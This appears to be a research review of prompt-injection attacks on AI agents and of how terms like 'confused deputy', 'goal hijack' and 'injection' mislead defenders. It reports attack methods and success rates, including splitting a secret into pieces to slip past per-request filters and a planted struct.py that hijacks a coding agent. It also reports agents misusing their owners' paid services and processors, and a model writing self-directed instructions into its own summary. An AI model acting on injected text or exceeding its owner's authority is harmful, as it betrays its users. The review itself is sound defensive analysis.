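| A harmful action close to that step | 2.8% to 12.8% | 4.0% to 21.1% |

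On every model, both kinds of nearby attack succeeded more often than attacks that set a new task. For example, with Claude Opus 5 on AgentDyn, no attack that set a new task worked, but attacks using an incorrect version of the next step succeeded at 16.5% of positions.

This suggests that a small change gets past a model more easily than a new task, but it doesn't show that the attacker gains more. A thief gains nothing, for example, from making a payment start a day late. When an attack changed the recipient, Gong and colleagues allowed only recipients already in the task or its history, so the attack could not introduce a thief's own account. Their attack generator also saw the user's request and the correct next step, which the sender of a forged invoice normally would not see.

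The success checks also differed. A nearby attack succeeded if the agent made the right tool call with the right values, whereas a new task had to produce the intended change in the simulated environment. Some of the harmful attacks do not leave the user's task intact. If the agent's next step only read something, the generator chose a tool that would change something instead. In one example, the user wants to star a repository, a way of bookmarking it, and the attack has the agent delete it first. Gong and colleagues say their comparison does not establish which approach works better for a fixed goal.

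Zhang and colleagues gave the agent different reasons for the same harmful decision, such as granting an inflated refund. Without a defence, text that stated the attacker's goal outright succeeded 15.0% of the time. False rules succeeded 21.2% of the time, false claims about which actions were possible 19.0%, and false claims about the current situation 18.6%. Warnings about consequences and misleading interpretations of the data did slightly worse than stating the goal.

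Models also seem to recognise an attack more readily when it states its goal. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly resisted such attacks, it identified the text as manipulative 69.2% of the time, a higher rate than for any other kind of attack. A thief who wants a larger refund may therefore do better with a false policy than with a direct instruction. The experiment has no version in which the attack replaces the user's task, so it doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain or lose by setting a new one.

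These comparisons could change if the attacker can keep trying. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested injections against seven agents and found that the original texts succeeded on no more than 4% of tasks. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts per task, revising the text in response to the agent, success rose to 30.7% on Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant, and to as much as 95.4% on others. Gong and colleagues fixed their texts in advance, so their low success rates for new tasks probably understate the danger from a persistent attacker.

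Even after revision, attacks on the two most resistant models succeeded far more often when they only had to change the agent's answer than when they had to change something in an application. The success rates were 40.6% and 7.9% of tasks, respectively, with Sonnet 5, and 81.4% and 28.5% with GPT-5.5. A supplier who only needs the assistant to recommend its bid therefore has an easier job than a thief who needs it to make a payment.

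*CounterSteer* (2026) ranks a call to a tool of the attacker's choice as more severe than an attacker's value in a legitimate call. This ranking makes sense for an agent with many powers. It makes less sense for the invoice assistant, where a forged account number in case A can cost the owner as much as the second payment in case C. An attacker gains most from setting the task when the agent has powers that the user's task does not need. If the assistant could make only one payment, the attacker would have little reason to prefer a new task to a new account number.

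### Secrets sent in pieces

An attacker who controls the task can also specify a procedure with several steps. Hardy's user could choose where the debugging output went but could not tell the compiler to split it among four files. Lan and colleagues tested a similar instruction in *Silent Egress*, their study of web previews.

In one set of tests, the user asked for a summary of a page, and hidden instructions on the page told the agent to send a secret from its prompt to the attacker. Data reached the attacker in 423 of 480 runs (88%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the reply to the user showed no sign of the leak. The agent sent nothing to the attacker in 120 control runs with harmless pages. This is the pattern of case B, in which the attacker adds a task and the requested one still looks normal.

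Half of the runs told the agent to send the secret whole, and half told it to split the secret into four parts and send each separately. Splitting lowered the success rate from 99% to 77%, probably because it added steps that the model could get wrong, but it also made the attack harder to detect. The first outgoing request contained sensitive information in 97% of the runs that sent the secret whole and 26% of the runs that split it. A filter that inspects one request at a time would therefore miss much more when the secret is split.

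These figures are high partly because Lan and colleagues set up the test to favour the attacker. They used one small model, qwen2.5:7b, put the secret in its prompt, and gave it almost no standing instructions. Adding an instruction to ignore commands in web content lowered the attack's success rate in one configuration from 100% to 67%, and marking the content as untrusted made no difference. A list of approved destinations stopped every leak, although the agent attempted one in all 30 runs.

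Lan and colleagues suggest that larger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The lower averages for flagship models in the task-aligned tests give some reason to doubt this, as do the results of a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition's 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. A determined attacker would do better than this per-attempt rate by trying repeatedly, but the 88% figure does not apply to agents in general.

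### Attacks on deployed agents

Reporters group some attacks on real agents with prompt injection even though they involve no injected text. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes a flaw that the firm Manifold Security published in July. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. It did not check that a click came from the user, so another browser extension could start one of these tasks and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this happened silently.

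This case counts as task substitution because the attacker sets the task, but the attacker can only choose from nine tasks that Anthropic wrote and can't add any text. As in classic confused deputy cases, an ordinary check on where the click came from would fix the vulnerability, without any improvement in how the model reads text.

Zeng and colleagues report two attacks outside their simulated environment, on agents they had deployed themselves. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a requester asked an agent to evaluate a model on some samples. The agent ran the evaluation through the paid service its owner had configured and returned the results without revealing the service's access key. In a group on Lark, a workplace chat application, an agent used graphics processors to train a model for someone who had no right to use them. Both attacks are task substitution because the owner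 had not asked for either job. The attacks show that task substitution can work in real applications, but the researchers controlled the agents, so no outsider lost anything.

The Instagram account thefts belong with resource substitution, because the recovery system's task stayed the same.

| Case | What the attacker supplied | Result | Kind of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | A choice of nine built-in tasks | Access to private mail, documents and calendar | Task |
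| Moltbook agent | A request to evaluate a model | Use of the owner's paid service | Task |
| Lark agent | A request to train a model | Use of the available graphics processors | Task |
| Instagram account recovery | An account and an email address | Control of the account | Resource |

In all four cases the attacker approached the deputy directly, as Hardy's user did. None is a clear example of an attacker planting instructions in a document or email that an agent later reads for someone else. Willison's GitHub example from 2025 is such a case, in which instructions in a public issue led an agent to publish private code. It combines a new task with a new resource, because the agent did something its user had not requested and used repositories unrelated to the request.

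Four cases can't show which kind of attack is more common, especially when two are researchers' demonstrations. Unnoticed attacks are also less likely to be reported, and a changed account number may look like a clerical error. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for the indirect form.

Better evidence may come from a three-week public bug bounty on indirect prompt injection, run by the security firm Gray Swan. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the bounty targets the software that companies use to run agents in production. If the organisers record whether each successful attack changed a value, added a task or replaced the user's task, their results could show which kind of attack succeeds most often on real agents.

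## Where the borrowed terms mislead

Most terms for these attacks are older than language models. Hardy called a compiler a confused deputy, and "injection" comes from databases. Each term carries assumptions about the system it first described, and a designer who applies those assumptions to an agent may protect the wrong thing.

### "Confused", "tricked" and "coerced"

Hardy called the compiler confused because it "serves two masters" and, although its task was fixed, had no way to specify whose authority it was using for each part.

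The word suggests that the invoice assistant's job is settled too, and that it only needs help choosing the right authority. A designer might give it one set of credentials for the owner's business and another for its own housekeeping, much like Tymshare's system call for switching hats. In case B, the model has taken the email to be a request from the owner, so the assistant would forward the mail using the owner's credentials, which are the right ones for such a request.

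The verb "coerce" also causes trouble. The thread that Miller started in March 2026 discusses an explanation of the confused deputy by Google's chatbot Gemini, which wrote that an attacker can "coerce" the deputy. Miller asked why it had not written "trick", since the attacker isn't coercing anything. Gemini conceded the point, but then defended "coerce" by saying that the deputy's own code compels it to act once it has accepted the input. The usage is common in cloud security. SANS, a security training company, attributes to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a definition in which an entity without permission "coerces" a more privileged one.

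"Coercion" implies that the deputy recognises the demand and gives in, so the obvious defence is to make it refuse more firmly, but Hardy's compiler had no reason to refuse. "Trick", like "confused", implies that the deputy is mistaken, so both words may suit an agent better than the compiler. Mellafe Zuvic uses "induced", which fits both the compiler and the agent.

### The requester behind a "deputy"

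A deputy acts for somebody, so a reader who sees the word may ask who made the request. At Tymshare, the user who ran the compiler did. But in indirect prompt injection, as *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out, the attacker never interacts with the model directly.

A designer who expects a known requester will try to identify that requester more reliably. Gemini recommended this in the March thread, citing AWS settings that make a service check which account or resource a request came from. For the invoice assistant, such a check would correctly identify the owner every time.

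In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, engineer Nik Kale describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise a PDF, and hidden instructions in the file make the agent change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset. The credentials are valid and the record of who delegated what to whom is complete. Kale argues that these controls establish who is making a request but not whether anybody asked for it.

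### Whose privileges escalate

Gemini followed common usage in calling the confused deputy a form of "privilege escalation", a general security term. The phrase suggests that a user gains rights. This happens in Quarkslab's example of a medical assistant that summarises patients' records, because a patient can get it to reveal other people's. Checking each query against the patient's own permissions would prevent this.

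The same check does nothing in case B, because the owner is allowed to forward the mail and gains no rights from the attack, which harms the owner. For the same reason, Siu and colleagues' March definition doesn't count case B as a confused deputy.

*Delegation Without Trust* instead defines escalation as injected content making an agent acquire or use permissions that its task doesn't require. By that definition, case B is an escalation but case C is not, because paying the invoice already requires the permission to pay. Two teams could therefore both report that their agents resist privilege escalation after testing for different things.

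### What "capability" now means

Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an introduction for programmers, warns that people often use "capabilities" to mean what a system can do, but in security the term refers to what it has permission to do. CaMeL uses the word in a third sense, for its provenance tags, which Miller discussed in Karp's 2025 thread.

Mellafe Zuvic uses "capability gating" to mean deciding which tools a model can call, but also reports "capability-adjusted" attack rates, where "capability" means the model's skill. *Delegation Without Trust* uses "capability token" for a signed credential that its holder can narrow but not widen, which is close to Hardy's sense. The same paper uses "capability inspection" to mean reading a framework's code to see what protections it offers.

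The most serious of these mix-ups is probably treating a tool on a menu as a capability in Hardy's sense. Giving an agent only a payment tool doesn't amount to capability security, though a developer may think it does, because the account number still arrives as text from an invoice, much as the compiler's file name came from a user. Checking the account number's format doesn't help, because the attacker's number is as well formed as the supplier's.

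### From a program's intent to a person's

Hardy's "intents" were about which authority was meant for each of the compiler's writes, not what the user wanted. Kale uses "intent" to mean whether the user asked for an action, and proposes enforcing it with a "signed intent digest".

The software around the model creates the digest when the user makes a request. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the request and a declared operation, then signs the result. Every tool call must carry the digest, and a tool rejects any call that doesn't match the declared operation. In case B, if the owner's request was declared as a payment, the mail tool would reject any call to forward a message.

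In cases A and C, the attacker's payment is also a payment, so it matches. The hash can show that nobody altered the owner's sentence, but not which payments the sentence covers. The digest therefore records something close to an intent in Hardy's sense, a purpose attached to an operation. A designer who takes "intent" to mean what the owner wants will expect too much of the digest. Kale also suggests splitting important actions into a draft and a separate confirmation, with optional human approval.

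Capability designers have a way to learn what a person wants. In Habitat Chronicles' example, a user picks a document in a file dialog, and the operating system gives the word processor access to that document only. The user's choice identifies the file and grants the permission. But an owner who says "pay the latest invoice" has not directly picked the account to be paid.

The alternative is to ask the user to approve each access, which Habitat Chronicles calls "pretty dismal" in practice because people learn to click yes. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, reports on an experiment published by Anthropic that supports this. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission prompt, and only 13.6% refused it.

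### Why "injection" suggests escaping

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by escaping special characters or sending values separately from the query, so the word "injection" can lead developers to look for an equivalent way to clean a prompt. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) instead calls prompt injection an architectural problem that a better system prompt cannot remove.

Lan and colleagues compare their web-preview attack with server-side request forgery, in which an attacker controls the details of a request that a server sends. In their attack, the model composes the request, so the attacker never has to specify its form. A filter that looks for malformed requests would find nothing wrong.

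The word "injection" also implies that somebody outside the system supplied the text. In September 2026, Willison used "self-generated prompt injections" to describe a case that OpenAI had found during training. Agents summarise their work when the prompt grows too long, and one model added instructions to its own summary, including that it did not answer to corporations or governments. It then went back to its programming task, and OpenAI saw no change in its behaviour. No attacker was involved, but the case shows a weakness in any design that marks emails as untrusted and treats the agent's own summaries as trusted, since a model could also copy an attacker's instruction into a summary.

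### Karp's objections, and least privilege

Karp objected to five items in Gemini's explanation, and said that many people working with Karp on AI agent safety had the same misunderstandings. Two of the items were supposed examples of the problem. The first attributed a cloud-service case to an overly permissive trust policy, but Karp blamed a system in which one service can act for another only by impersonating it. The second was scripts that run with an administrator's rights and fail to clean their input. Karp replied that the confused deputy has nothing to do with badly cleaned input, and indeed the name BILL contained nothing to clean.

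The other three were remedies:

| Remedy | Karp's objection |
|---|---|
| Input checking | The deputy may need to know the requester's permissions, and revealing them can break policy or the law, such as the US health privacy law HIPAA |
| Extra identifiers that show whom a request is for | When the compiler updates its log, it acts for itself and not for the requester |
| Least privilege, or giving a program only the permissions it needs | It solves other problems but has nothing to do with this one |

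Karp traced these remedies to the belief that the deputy has a bug. Cutting permissions doesn't address the problem because, as Matt Rice suggested in the same thread, a system with a confused deputy may contain exactly the same permissions as a sound one, but with unintended connections between the parties.

The case for least privilege is stronger when an attacker can change the task. In the notation used for Gallo's definition, $Priv(D)$ is the set of pairs of an operation and a resource that the deputy's permissions cover. Hardy's user could choose the resource, but the compiler's code fixed the operation, so the user could at most reach

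$$\{(write, r) : (write, r) \in Priv(D)\}.$$

If the compiler had also had permission to send mail, the user could not have exploited that permission, because no part of the compiler sent mail. With task substitution, the attacker may be able to use any permission in $Priv(D)$ that the agent has a tool for, including those that no legitimate task needs.

Least privilege therefore matters more for agents, because it limits which tasks an attacker can set. Karp's objection still holds for cases A and C, where the attacker uses a permission that the owner's task needs.

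*Delegation Without Trust* simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker controlled a sub-agent, an agent that does part of another agent's work. The sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment with a general credential, but only 1.5 on average with a credential narrowed to its assignment. That figure is the average number of actions in an assignment, so a similar reduction in practice depends on someone being able to define a real task as narrowly. It also doesn't measure misuse of the actions that remain.

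### The same words in current taxonomies

*Delegation Without Trust* defines a confused deputy as an agent manipulated by injected content into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. It adds, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The paper's defence is a broker that checks each call's credential and the limits attached to it. The paper reports that the broker blocks this attack, but its checks can only stop uses outside the limits. If the owner's limits allowed two payments, the broker would let through the second payment in case C, which would be authorised but unintended.

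The security project OWASP classifies these risks differently in its list of ten risks for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The list illustrates the first risk, Agent Goal Hijack, with EchoLeak, in which a hidden prompt made an AI assistant leak data. The third, Identity and Privilege Abuse, covers agents that can act far beyond their intended scope because of leaked credentials.

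Sotiropoulos's January 2026 slides, *Agentic Security*, describe goal hijack as steering an agent "toward someone else's objectives" and privilege abuse as inheriting too much authority. They use "confused deputy" only for privilege abuse. In their example, a powerful GitHub access token leaks to a low-privilege agent, and an attacker then gets the agent to publish or delete a private repository. But the slides also note that in EchoLeak, Microsoft's Copilot leaked data "using the victim's permissions", which is why many writers would call that a confused deputy too.

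Kale classifies the confused deputy under goal hijack. In *OWASP ASI03*, the security vendor PointGuard AI puts it under privilege abuse, but the deputy there is a high-privilege agent that accepts instructions relayed by a low-privilege one.

| Source | What makes something a confused deputy | Hardy's compiler? | Case B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Delegation Without Trust* | Injected content steers an agent that has legitimate authority | No | Yes |
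| Sotiropoulos | An agent acts on credentials it should not have inherited | Arguably, since its license was too broad | No, it is goal hijack |
| PointGuard AI | A high-privilege agent trusts a low-privilege one | Only by analogy | No, there is one agent |
| Kale, in SC Media | A program misuses its own authority, and nobody checks what the user asked for | Yes | Yes |
| Siu and colleagues, in March | The agent has a permission that its user lacks | Yes | No |

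OWASP's categories also separate attacks that have the same result. Case B is goal hijack, but case A fits the second risk, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, which includes attackers influencing the values an agent passes to a tool. If the assistant wrongly told the owner it had checked the invoice, and the owner then approved the payment, the attack would fall under the ninth risk, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation.

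The remedies for goal hijack and privilege abuse differ less than the categories themselves. Descope, an identity vendor, quotes OWASP's advice to "minimize impact" of goal hijack through least privilege and human approval. For privilege abuse, the advice is to issue narrow, short-lived credentials for each task. "Minimize impact" describes least privilege accurately, because it limits the damage but doesn't stop the attacker from changing the goal.

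### Replacement terms

"Goal hijack" makes clear that the attacker changed the task, which "confused deputy" does not. But it leaves out whose authority the agent used, and it does not cover case A, where the goal stays the same. "Hijack" also suggests that the attacker takes full control. Sotiropoulos warns in the slides that a planted instruction can "flip the entire plan", but in case B the assistant may pay the invoice as planned and also forward the mail, so a monitor that looked for abandoned tasks would miss the attack.

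The slides also call this risk "Agent Behavior Hijack", and OWASP's December 2025 press release uses a similar name. An attacker who alters an account number changes the assistant's behaviour but not its goal, so "behavior hijack" covers case A. But the term is so broad that it also covers nearly every other attack on an agent.

Willison used "confused environment" in August 2026 for an attack that Rehberger had devised against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent downloads and unpacks an archive, then runs code that loads base64, a standard Python module that needs another module called struct. Python loads struct.py from the unpacked archive instead of the standard one. Rehberger reported that the attack worked 80% of the time. A reader pointed out that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website, and Willison agreed that the attack was not a classic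 prompt injection.

The new term preserves a useful distinction, since training a model to ignore strangers' instructions does little against an attack that needs no instructions. But it seems to misplace the confusion, because Python found the file by its normal rules. Hardy's vocabulary describes the attack better. In his terms, struct.py is a Trojan horse, because the attacker wrote it and the victim's software ran it with the victim's authority. That description supports Rehberger's advice to run coding agents in a sandbox, restrict their network access and keep credentials out of their reach.

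"Designation" and "authority" also still apply unchanged. In case A, the invoice designates the account and the owner's login supplies the authority to pay it. Separating the two shows the designer that the problem to fix is who gets to name the account. "Goal hijack", "injection" and "confused environment" don't capture this distinction.
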